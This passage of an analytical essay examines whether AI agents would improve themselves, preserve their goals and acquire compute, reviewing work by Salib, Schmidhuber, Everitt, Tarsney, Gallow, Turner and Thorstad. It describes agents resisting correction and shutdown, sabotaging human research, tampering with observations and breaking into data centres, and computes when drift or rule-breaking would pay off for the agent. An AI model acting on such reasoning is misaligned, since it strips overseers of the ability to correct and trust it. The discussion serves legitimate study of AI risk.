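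Tadepalli, like Cunningham and colleagues, estimates returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil and colleagues found that this shortcut probably overstates returns substantially in computer chess. Research effort is also hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. If effort has grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the true return is lower. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that better estimates will require companies to disclose how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

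The value r = 1 matters especially for an agent that does its own research, because each improvement also speeds up the work on the next one. If twice the research effort produces results twice as fast, then at r = 1.07 each doubling of efficiency takes about 4 percent less time than the one before, even on fixed hardware, while at r = 0.825 each takes 16 percent more.

This assumes that the agent can do every part of the research. In Tadepalli's model, which leaves out the compute that experiments need, tasks that only humans can do may slow progress. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49 percent of the simulations, though Tadepalli says this figure is not a probability. Cunningham and colleagues include experiments and data among the possible bottlenecks. They calculate that each one-point rise in a standard index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by 15 percent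 for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They roughly estimate that the actual increase has been 9 percent since coding agents arrived, but they think it is rising.

These estimates all describe a company or a whole field, and a single agent is usually in a weaker position. If an agent adds 1 percent to the research its field has already done, an r of 1.07 implies that the best available algorithms improve by about 1.1 percent. It can often gain far more by waiting for others to publish and copying their work, which requires no research programme.

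## Changing one's own algorithms without changing one's goals

An agent that finds or copies a better algorithm still has to incorporate it. The change serves the agent's purposes only if the modified agent, or the successor that replaces it, still pursues the original final goals. This condition is goal preservation, and how hard it is to meet depends mostly on what the agent changes.

### From more processors to a new mind

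For example, an agent might plan deliveries with the goal of having as many parcels as possible arrive on time. The table lists four changes it could make, starting with the least disruptive to the agent.

| Change | Example | What the agent has to check |
|---|---|---|
| More of the same hardware | A second processor for the same planning program | That the program runs correctly on it |
| A faster algorithm with the same outputs | A route-finder that gets the same routes in a tenth of the steps | That the routes really are the same |
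| A better heuristic | A new rule of thumb for judging which routes look promising | That the new choices get more parcels there on time |
| A retrained or new mind | A larger neural network that takes over the planning | What the new network will pursue |

Adding a second processor leaves the agent's whole program unchanged, including whatever part represents its goal. The agent may then find plans that it never had time to find before, and some of them may alarm its owners. But those plans are better by the agent's own standards, so it has to do almost nothing to preserve its goal.

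A faster algorithm needs more checking, but the agent can check its answers against the old one's. If the two produce identical routes for 3,000 randomly chosen problems, the agent can be 95 percent confident that they differ on fewer than one problem in a thousand. For some algorithms, the agent can prove that the two never differ.

This test doesn't work for a better heuristic, because its answers are supposed to be different. The agent has to judge those answers against its goal, which it can do if it stores the goal separately from its heuristics. A chess program, for example, can change how it evaluates positions without changing the rule that defines winning. If an agent has no separate record of its goal and pursues only what its heuristics steer it towards, changing the heuristics could change the goal.

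An agent that builds a new mind can test how this successor behaves, but different goals can produce the same behaviour in tests. Salib describes an AI that researchers trained to open locked chests in a virtual world where chests always outnumbered keys. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. It had learned to value the keys themselves, a mistake known as goal misgeneralization. Tests run only where keys were scarce would not have revealed this.

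### Salib's argument against self-improvement

Salib applies the usual case for fearing more capable AI to an AI that is considering whether to improve itself. His version has five main premises:

1. A very capable system can have almost any final goal, so it need not share its maker's.
2. Whatever its goal, it will find it useful to protect itself and acquire resources, if necessary at its maker's expense.
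3. Getting a more capable system to share its maker's goals (the alignment problem) is about as hard for an AI as for humans.
4. An AI that is able to improve itself will understand this danger.
5. It will be able to improve itself before it can solve the alignment problem.

Such an AI would therefore decline to improve itself until it had solved alignment. Salib predicts that progress will level off for a while when AIs reach roughly human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

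The third premise needs the most defence, because an AI, unlike a human, may be able to copy its objective function, the formula that scored it during training, into its successor. Salib replies that if the formula rewards each system only for the paperclips it makes itself, copying it creates a more capable competitor. The AI could instead have both systems share a single formula, stored in one place. But the original may have learned to value *bending metal* into paperclips, and the successor may discover that casting them is more efficient and learn to value casting. The successor would then score better on the shared formula but, from the original's point of view, waste metal on the wrong activity. The original can't easily pass on this learned goal, because it is scattered across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret.

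Salib supports the last two premises by comparing the skills involved. An agent that sets out to improve itself has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable agent might pursue them in unexpected ways. That understanding is most of what it needs to see the danger. It also needs advanced machine learning skills. Building a capable AI with the right goals is harder still, since that is only one of many ways to build a capable AI. If alignment is instead the easier problem, AIs could improve themselves safely, but humans would probably be close to solving alignment too. The forum post *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* draws the same connection and concludes that a misaligned AI could take off rapidly only if it could solve alignment for itself.

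The argument is most convincing for a retrained or new mind. For faster hardware, Salib himself describes the risk as relatively low. He adds that the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people would notice, but an agent that rents processors doesn't need one. He also says that a mind running much faster might develop different priorities because the physical world would seem so slow to it, which is more plausible for a millionfold speedup than for a doubling.

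An agent could also run more copies of itself. Salib objects that if its goal is to maximise the metal that *it* bends, each copy will want to maximise its own bending and will compete with the others. He expects goals of this kind to be the default, since training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. This doesn't quite follow, because he also says that training does not settle which goal a system learns when several would earn the same reward, and "metal that I bend" and "bent metal" usually would. An agent worried about its copies could also give each copy one short task and delete the copy afterwards.

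An agent has many intermediate options, such as attaching a calculator, a search engine or a specialised model to itself and leaving the rest of its mind alone. Each change might make it better at checking the next. Backups would help if a change went wrong, but only if something other than the changed agent decided when to restore them. An agent whose goals had changed would want to keep its new goals.

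Simple goals are also easier to pass on. An agent programmed to calculate digits of pi can state its goal in one line, whereas nobody can write down everything humans value. Salib accepts that two systems have the same goal if both care about every paperclip in the universe, whoever makes it. The problem he raises about unreadable goals concerns systems that acquired their goals in training. Today's most capable AI systems did, so the reply is weak for them, but it works for the explicitly programmed agents that Omohundro mostly had in mind.

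### When the risk is worth taking

Even an agent that can't rule out a change in its goals may do well to take the chance. Suppose it has a 0.5 chance of achieving its goal as it is, and would have a 0.8 chance after an improvement that left its goal intact. Let d be the probability of drift, meaning that the improved agent pursues something else, and suppose that drift means certain failure. Improving is worthwhile if

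(1 − d) × 0.8 > 0.5

which holds when d is below 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 37.5 percent. An agent that already had a 0.75 chance of success should accept a risk of only 6.25 percent for the same improvement.

The limit also depends on what the drifted agent would do. It rises to 60 percent if the drifted agent would still achieve the original goal 30 percent of the time, perhaps because the two goals overlap. It falls to about 17 percent if the drifted agent would do as much harm, judged by the original goal, as success would do good.

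These limits are much higher than most people would accept for a risk of human extinction. So even if Salib is right that alignment is as hard for AIs as for humans, an AI might reasonably go ahead where humans should not, because an agent that is likely to fail anyway has much less to lose than humans do.

An agent under threat has even less to lose, but the threat makes self-improvement more attractive only if the improvement would remove it. Salib notes that people tend to stop running old models when they have better ones. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that people will replace the agent with a system that has other goals. The agent's chance of success without the improvement then falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If the improvement would remove the threat, the agent should accept a risk of drift of up to 62.5 percent. If the threat would remain, the chances of success with and without the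 improvement fall in the same proportion, and the limit stays at 37.5 percent.

Salib suggests that AIs under such pressure could instead agree not to improve themselves, since they might be able to inspect each other's code and there may at first be very few of them. They might even sabotage human research to prevent better models. He acknowledges that this cooperation could break down as humans create more AIs.

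Small risks accumulate when an agent improves itself repeatedly. If it takes ten steps to get from 0.5 to 0.8, and the intermediate steps are worth nothing by themselves, the whole series is worthwhile only if the risk at each step is below about 4.6 percent. If each step is useful and halves the agent's chance of failure, but carries a 10 percent risk of drift, the agent's overall chance of success changes as follows:

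| Improvements | Success if the goal survives | Chance that the goal survives | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.675 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.810 | 0.709 |
| 3 | 0.938 | 0.729 | 0.683 |

The agent should stop after two improvements, even if further ones use no resources at all.

An agent with an unbounded goal might keep improving itself until it has almost certainly lost that goal. Suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible, and each improvement would let it make ten times as many but carries the same 10 percent risk of drift. Every improvement multiplies the expected number of paperclips by nine, so the agent should always take another. But the chance that it still wants paperclips falls to about 12 percent after 20 improvements and about 0.5 percent after 50.

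### Proving that a change is worthwhile

An agent could avoid gambling by changing itself only when it has a proof that the change is worth making. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a theoretical agent that works this way, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on self-referential statements inspired it.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, its utility function, and the resources that computing uses. The proof searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than keeping the current code. When it finds both, the machine switches. The new program may rewrite anything in the old software, including the proof searcher.

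Schmidhuber proves that this procedure won't settle for the first small improvement it finds and miss a better one. If the machine keeps its current code, it continues to search, so the value of keeping that code includes any better replacements the search would find later. As long as its axioms are consistent, the machine cannot prove that it should switch now if waiting for one of those replacements has higher expected utility.

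The machine also protects its goals, because the proof uses its present utility function. It adopts a rewrite that changes those goals only if the change would increase utility under that function.

Some changes are easy to prove useful. The machine only has to show that switching has higher utility than not switching, which it can do without calculating the utility of switching. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. Installing it takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, so a proof that it is worthwhile might be short. Like the second change in the delivery agent's table, this is a faster algorithm with the same outputs, and proof works well for changes of this kind.

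For more ambitious changes, requiring proof can rule out large improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some changes that would help. In practice it will also miss improvements whose proofs need more time or memory than it has. Suppose the best change it can prove useful would raise its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.55, while an unprovable one would raise it to 0.8 but with a 10 percent risk of drift. If drift means failure, the second change gives an overall chance of 0.72, so requiring proof lowers the machine's chance of success by 0.17.

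Finding proofs can also take an extremely long time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries every possible proof-generating program, giving more time to shorter ones. He shows that it takes at most a constant factor longer than the best such program would alone, but the constant can be enormous. If the best program consists of ten instructions, each chosen from 64 possibilities, the factor is around 64¹⁰, or 10¹⁸. A proof that this program could produce in one second might take the searcher over 30 billion years to find. The machine can speed up its searcher, but first it has to find a proof that doing so is worthwhile.

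A proof is also only as reliable as its axioms. If the axioms misdescribe the environment, the machine may prove that a harmful change is useful. And they have to contain the machine's utility function, which Salib's trained AI can't write down.

### Perfect agents and nearly perfect ones

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked when an agent that is free to rewrite itself will do so harmfully. In their model, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy or utility function that it will use at the next step. It can make any change at any time. They show that the outcome depends on how the agent evaluates its future, and distinguish three kinds of agent:

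- A *hedonistic* agent evaluates each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its future actions as though its policy could not change.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and takes into account that a changed agent will act differently.

One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it enter a command that permanently sets its utility to the maximum of 1. Suppose the agent wins half its games, with each win worth 1, and has a discount factor of 0.9, so its future counts as much as ten games. If it doesn't enter the command, it expects a total utility of 5. If it does, it will play carelessly and win perhaps one game in ten.

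The hedonistic agent expects 10 from entering the command, because its future self will be perfectly satisfied, so it enters it. The realistic agent expects 1, because it still counts wins, so it refuses. The ignorant agent expects 5 either way, because it doesn't realise that its play would get worse. It is therefore indifferent to entering the command and could ruin itself by accident.

Everitt and colleagues consider a realistic agent, which foresees what a change to itself will do and judges the change by its present goals. They prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts through self-modification will do equally well by its original utility function in the situations it actually reaches. Omohundro's expectation that agents will protect their goals therefore holds for realistic agents, but not for every agent that maximises something.

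Harmless here means harmless to the *agent's* goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. If the designers meant it to keep learning what to value, it may switch that learning off. It might also stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its observations, for example by making the chess program report wins that never happened.

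The theorem gives only limited support to self-improvement, because the agent in the model already knows the best action in every situation and takes no time to work it out. More compute or a better algorithm would be worth nothing to it. Everitt and colleagues mention that some changes could save computation, but their model doesn't assign any value to the saving. They show that a perfect agent can safely have the option of changing itself, but their result doesn't establish that it would be safe for an imperfect agent to use that option.

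*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines agents that make small mistakes. One such agent always chooses an option whose expected utility is within a small amount, ε, of the best available. It never falls further behind than that if it can't modify itself, but if it can, its later versions may do much worse.

The reason is discounting. With a discount factor of γ, a loss n steps from now counts for only γⁿ times as much today. The agent may therefore adopt a policy that will lose up to ε/γⁿ from that point on, because that loss is worth no more than ε today. If utility per step is between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the most the agent can gain or lose is 100. Suppose ε is 1. After 100 steps the agent may be losing 2.7, after 230 steps about 10, and after 460 steps everything. Making the agent a hundred times more accurate,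 with an ε of 0.01, only doubles the time before it may lose everything, to about 920 steps.

Other kinds of mistakes don't grow this way. Tětek and colleagues considered agents that always choose what seems best to them but have slightly wrong utility functions, beliefs or discount factors. With γ at 0.99, an agent can lose at most 0.2 out of 100 from an error of 0.001 in the utility of each step. It can lose up to 18 from an error of 0.001 in the probabilities it assigns, but this limit is the same after a thousand steps as at the start. The losses stay limited because these agents never choose a change that looks harmful to them, and their view of what is harmful is nearly right.

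The growing losses are a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues assume that nobody steps in to correct the agent. If the agent really does care less about the distant future, the losses matter little by its own standards at the start, because by those standards they total at most ε. The result is more worrying if the designers care about the long run themselves and chose the discount factor only to make planning easier.

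Still, the argument for self-improvement applies only to agents that Everitt and colleagues' reassuring theorem doesn't cover, because an agent has a use for more compute or a better mind only if it can't already find the best action.

### Does rationality require keeping one's goals?

The argument so far has been that an agent has a reason to avoid drift because a drifted successor won't pursue its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Instrumental rationality consists of taking suitable means to one's ends. Before an agent abandons a goal, it may be doing everything the goal requires of it. Afterwards, it no longer has the goal, so it isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. They conclude that the agent never neglects a required means to a goal it has at the time.

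A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper gives the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. This will take two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She doesn't press it, and the wall never gets painted. The critic considers Marian irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and must keep the goal to get it painted.

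Southan, Ward and Semler reply to this kind of objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure that one will lack the means to one's end, but they think the case is different when the means is the goal itself, because one fails only once the goal is gone. The critic answers that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, whether or not one ever fails at a goal one still has.

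The critic seems to be right about Marian if wanting the wall to be blue means wanting it to be blue on day two, whatever she wants by then. Southan replies to other commenters that an agent might have a final goal without caring about the future in this way, and that a superintelligence could be very unlike a human. This is possible, but it is hard to say what such a goal would be. One commenter doubts that something still counts as a goal if the agent doesn't mind whether it is achieved. Another points out that if an agent evaluates each moment by the values it will have then, it would want to give itself very easy goals, as Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent does. Southan says the paper is not about hedonistic agents and does not predict that AIs will change their goals.

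The practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that there may be other reasons to expect an AI to keep its goals. One is how the AI is designed. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* explains that an entity fixated on maximising a utility function would never choose an action if it could foresee that the action would alter that function. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards preserving them. A bias is weaker than a requirement, so both papers could be right.

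If rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals, Salib's argument is weaker. An AI that didn't mind becoming something else would have less reason to refuse a risky improvement, and the 37.5 percent limit would not apply to it. But it would also have less reason to improve. The benefits of a better mind come later, so they matter to the agent now only if it cares whether its present goal is achieved then. Marian has no more reason to buy a faster paint sprayer for day two than to press the button. An agent free to drop a difficult goal could do that instead of becoming more capable.

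### Can AI judge and correct a successor?

Experiments can partly show how well AI systems can prevent drift. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on ten measurable faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data to improve a model's scores on several safety tests at once without making it much less capable. The best methods reduced all ten faults significantly. They also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on.

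The last result matters most here, because an agent that wants a more capable successor would similarly have to develop its methods on a small model and rely on them for a larger one. The study also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The researchers' methods did worse than the agents' best ones, and starting from human ideas didn't help the agents. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, since the researchers had only one attempt at each method.

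These results weaken Salib's premise that improvement comes well before alignment, but only for faults that people already know how to measure. Public benchmarks exist for deception and sycophancy, but none measures whether a successor still values bending metal. An agent that doesn't know its own goals could not easily write one.

Without a benchmark, the agent would need some other check for drift, and a check that is often wrong may be useless. Suppose the earlier agent, which could raise its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, faces a 50 percent risk of drift, so it shouldn't improve without checking. If a check is right 60 percent of the time, a successor that passes it still has a 40 percent chance of having drifted. This is above the limit of 37.5 percent, so the agent should ignore the check. If the check is right 80 percent of the time, the agent should improve whenever the successor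 passes, which raises its overall chance of success from 0.5 to 0.57. A perfect check would raise it to 0.65.

The agent could also combine several poor checks. If three checks are each right 60 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 65 percent of the time, which is just enough to be useful. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the mistakes would be independent. It considers a series of AI agents, each helping to align the next, and argues that their research could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor the agents notice. An agent can wait if it knows it has not solved alignment, but it will go ahead with confidence if it has made an error it did not notice. If the checks come from copies of the same model and share its blind spots, the majority is still right only about 60 percent of the time.

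## What formal results on instrumental convergence prove about compute

In the examples so far, we knew the agent's goals and payoffs. Several researchers have tried to prove more general results about what an agent will probably do when nobody knows its goals. Their theorems support parts of what Omohundro and Bostrom claim, but most of their models don't represent compute, and the agents in them need no time to think.

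### Free information

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an earlier version of the theorem in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had sketched the idea in an unpublished note.

Skyrms gives a short proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. Let g(k, j) be the probability that an experiment has result k, multiplied by the expected utility of action j given that result. An agent that chooses before seeing the result has to pick one action for every result, so it expects maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j). An agent that sees the result first can pick the best action for each one, so it expects Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j), which is at least as large. In the earliest example, the agent expects 1/2 if it chooses immediately and 7/12 if it first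 runs one free simulation of the unknown action.

Skyrms also states the theorem's conditions. The experiment must not spoil what it tests, as Costello does in an Abbott and Costello film when he lights a match to make sure he has kept it dry. The agent must also be certain that it will learn correctly from the result and then choose the best action. The theorem fails for a prisoner who expects a "mindworm" to make him believe the opposite of what he observes, and for a compulsive loser who learns correctly but then picks the worst option.

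An agent that expects its retrained successor to pursue different goals is in much the same position as the compulsive loser, because better information won't lead to choices that serve its present goals.

The theorem also depends on how the agent makes decisions. It fails for evidential decision theory, which values an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. In a version of Newcomb's problem, one box contains $1,000, and a second, opaque box contains $1,000,000 only if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take the opaque box alone. Skyrms argues that an evidential agent would refuse a free look inside the opaque box, because after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both would be evidence that the opaque box is empty.

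*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, given plausible theories of how they should decide. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem may be false even as general advice, and that looking first is rational only when it makes the agent's action depend on the answer to a question.

For an agent thinking of buying a processor, the biggest restriction is that Good's theorem covers only free learning, so it gives the agent no reason to pay any particular price. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the traditional view that apparent exceptions to the theorem involve a hidden cost of learning, which the agent has to weigh against the benefit of a better choice.

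### Power as a larger set of lotteries

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) applies similar reasoning to power. An agent moves through a decision tree in which it chooses the branch at some points and the branch is random at others. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each complete plan gives every outcome a probability, and this set of probabilities is called a lottery. The agent has more power at one point than at another if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries there.

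Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random to represent ignorance about its goals. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to have a given utility, that no pattern of utilities is impossible, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility and chooses at random when options tie.

His Proposition 1 is that a random agent choosing between two options is more likely to pick the one that offers every lottery the other does plus at least one more. Suppose the first option lets the agent bring about A or B, and the second lets it bring about A, B or C. If no two outcomes have the same utility, one agent in three likes C best and picks the second option. The others are indifferent and toss a coin, so a random agent picks the second option with probability two-thirds.

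The advantage may be tiny. If one option offers 99 outcomes and the other offers the same 99 plus one more, a random agent chooses the larger set 50.5 percent of the time, and only one agent in a hundred would give up anything for the extra outcome.

Proposition 2 is stronger but requires a more demanding kind of power. If one option expands the set of lotteries in every direction, a random agent is almost certain to choose it. For example, suppose an agent can pick one of three outcomes to have a probability of 0.6, leaving 0.2 for each of the others. A new resource would let it raise the probability of its chosen outcome to 0.8 and cut the others to 0.1 each. If its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0, the agent gains between 0.1 and 0.2, depending on how much it values the third. It would accept at least an 11 percent risk of the worst outcome to get the resource.

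Tarsney counts cognitive self-improvement as a way of acquiring information, because a better mind can learn more from the evidence it already has. If the information is free, the agent can always ignore it and keep every lottery it had. A random agent is therefore at least as likely to accept the improvement as to refuse it, and more likely to accept it if it adds a lottery. He groups compute with money and energy as all-purpose resources. If more compute makes an agent better at achieving *any* goal it might have, Proposition 2 applies.

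Tarsney's case for compute uses the stronger theorem, but that theorem's assumption is harder to satisfy, and he warns that it involves quite a bit of idealization. If an agent can already guarantee even one outcome, perhaps by doing nothing, no resource can expand its options in every direction, because an agent that likes that outcome best can't do any better.

His treatment of self-improvement has a different weakness, which is that he assumes agents are certain their utilities will never change and that they will keep maximising them. This is reasonable for an agent renting a processor, but it assumes away the risk that Salib thinks should stop an agent from building a new mind.

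### Trade-offs

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. An agent that spends 200 on a processor can no longer spend it on materials, so each choice rules out some lotteries that the other keeps. Tarsney accepts that his first two kinds of power will rarely if ever rank an agent's actual options.

Tarsney therefore tries a looser comparison, in which one set of lotteries counts as larger than another if it would contain the other after the outcomes were relabelled. This doesn't always predict what a random agent will do. In one of his examples, going up gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down offers more lotteries, but a random agent is equally likely to go either way, because it goes up if it prefers A to B and down if it prefers B to A. Tarsney can restore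 a bias towards power by requiring the larger set to surround the relabelled one on all sides.

No measure of power ranks every pair of options in a way that predicts the choices of random agents. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two kinds of influence over ten outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

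| Agent's goals | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent choosing between hardware for catching errors and hardware for searching for rare successes could face a similar problem. Even if both machines are equally fast, which one is worth more depends on the agent's goals.

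Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Almost every agent would find this attractive unless it was already doing very well or would have to give up a great deal to get it. He thinks the result may have relatively little predictive value when there are many agents of similar strength and seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Bostrom's special case of an agent that could become the first superintelligence relies on a similar opportunity.

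### Random desires and cognitive enhancement

Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but finds no better than even odds that the agent will enhance its cognition. He assumes that every possible world is equally likely to satisfy the agent, and that how much it likes one world is independent of how much it likes another. In a one-off decision, such an agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts.

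Gallow and Tarsney get different answers partly because Gallow lets agents care about how they reach an outcome. An agent calculating digits of pi might dislike interrupting its work to get something that would help later. If so, reaching A after enhancement and reaching A without it are different worlds, and enhancement rules out some worlds the agent could otherwise have reached.

Gallow does find a bias towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose enhancement leads to a choice of three worlds, and refusing leads to a choice of two others. Each of the five is equally likely to be the best, so there is a 60 percent chance that the agent should enhance itself. But enhancement doesn't always lead to more choices. An agent that signs a long contract for processors may have fewer choices later than one that keeps its money.

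Gallow also finds that, in decisions with three or more options, there is a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an unpredictable act averages the agent's desires over many worlds, so the act is less likely to be the best option. If an act could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability, its expected utility varies only half as much across random agents as it would if the result were certain. Gallow thinks that enhancement may leave more to chance, since the agent doesn't know what its enhanced self will choose. This would make enhancement less likely.

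One objection is that none of Gallow's models contains an action like enhancement, which would put the agent in a better position to pursue its goals later. His even-odds result compares two complete plans, whereas the claim about instrumental convergence concerns how the best plan is likely to begin. If 90 of 100 equally predictable plans begin with enhancement, then in any pair, each plan is equally likely to be the better one, but the best of the 100 has a 90 percent chance of beginning with enhancement.

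This is consistent with Gallow's own bias towards more choices, so the remaining disagreement is about what enhancement does. Enhancement might let an agent have larger effects without giving it more actions to choose from. If similar worlds tend to be about equally desirable, larger effects are valuable because they let the agent choose between worlds that differ more.

For example, if desirability follows a bell curve, an agent choosing between two worlds whose desirability has a correlation of 0.9 expects to end up 0.18 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.56 if the worlds are unrelated. Gallow's assumption that desires for different worlds are independent removes this advantage of choosing between less correlated worlds. The objection is convincing for an agent that has many actions left and can enhance itself quickly, but it doesn't establish that enhancement usually happens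 under these conditions. Gallow's two biases can still favor opposite choices.

### Keeping options open and gathering resources

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study agents that move between a finite number of states and receive a reward in each. They define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the reward functions it might have. In symbols,

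POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here R(s) is the reward in the current state s, V* is the value of acting optimally from there, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) leaves out a reward the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction turns the total future reward into an average per step.

If every state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can move in one step to any of k states and stay there has a power of k/(k + 1). Increasing k from one to two adds 0.17, but increasing it from ten to twenty adds only 0.04.

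Turner and colleagues' main result concerns two actions that lead to separate regions. If everything the agent could do in the first region has a counterpart in the second, then going to the second is optimal for at least as many reward functions, counted by swapping rewards between states. For example, suppose going left leads to one final state, going right leads to a choice of two, and the three rewards are 0, 1 and 3 in some order. A patient agent should go right in four of the six possible orders.

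Nothing in this result is specifically about compute. A modeller could add a state in which the agent has a faster processor, but the theorem would imply a bias toward that state only if the modeller had already assumed that it led to more options. The bias can also disappear if the agent cares only about the next state. In the paper's main example, an agent with a discount factor of 0 and independent random rewards is equally likely to go left or right.

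In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) quotes Turner and colleagues' conjecture that agents with discount factors close to 1 will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. He objects that the conjecture goes well beyond the theorems, which are about keeping options open and not about resources.

He also shows how much the result depends on the choice of states. Replacing the single "shut down" state with Dreamland, a large enough network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, would make the theorem imply that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would regard all these states as much the same, then counting states can't show that it would avoid shutdown either. A similar problem affects compute, since a modeller could describe owning a faster processor as one state or as a thousand.

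*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) represents resources directly. It divides the universe into regions and lets the agent spend resources gathered in one region on actions in another. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions that uses some resources, always returns them, and produces something extra.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" considers an agent that doesn't care what happens in a region but could gain more resources there than it uses, and so reach a better outcome elsewhere. It proves that every optimal plan then gathers resources in that region. This also holds if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose there. In the paper's toy example, an agent tries to set as many bits as possible to 1. If it doesn't care about one region, and enough bits elsewhere start at 0, it burns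 all or all but one of that region's bits for energy.

The term "cheap lunch" is meant to include investments such as solar panels, which use energy at first and return it later. The formal definition is narrower, because it requires every action to return what it uses immediately. An idle processor that an agent can use without giving anything up could qualify, but one it has to buy would not, because the agent doesn't get the money back. The theorem therefore covers compute only when the agent immediately recovers whatever it uses to get it.

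### Other values

The traveller with a choice of plane tickets had a cheaper way to reach the same goal. Thorstad argues that an agent may also not pursue something that would help it because its other values count against it. He says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Gallow similarly says being a billionaire might help him, but he would rather keep the time it would take to become one.

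The bank example rules out only one way of getting money. Thorstad also says he very much hopes to be paid every month. Suppose an agent has a goal worth 100, and more compute would raise its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of 30. It can rent the compute for 5 or break into a data centre, which would violate a value it weighs at 40. The agent should rent the compute if it can and do without it otherwise.

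If the goal is worth 1,000 instead, the gain is 300 and the agent should break in if renting is impossible. A value with a fixed weight may therefore restrain an agent with modest goals but not one with an unbounded goal. To rule out a means whatever the stakes, the value has to work as an absolute limit or gain weight as the stakes rise. Thorstad replies that showing that power is useful doesn't show that AI systems will have goals strong enough to swamp their other values, and that this takes a separate argument.

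Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion to seeking power would defeat even his Proposition 2. But if we know nothing about an agent's values, he considers an aversion no more likely than an attraction, so the average agent might still be inclined to seek power. Thorstad doubts we should treat trained agents this way. He values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her, and doesn't think he could easily have had the opposite preference. Similarly, developers may train an assistant to respect its computing budget, and counting the other values it might have had does not make that training more likely to fail.

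In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions whether agents have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. He argues that Bostrom's case that they do needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that two leading accounts, one based on probability and one on fit, undermine that case.

### Perfect planners and real ones

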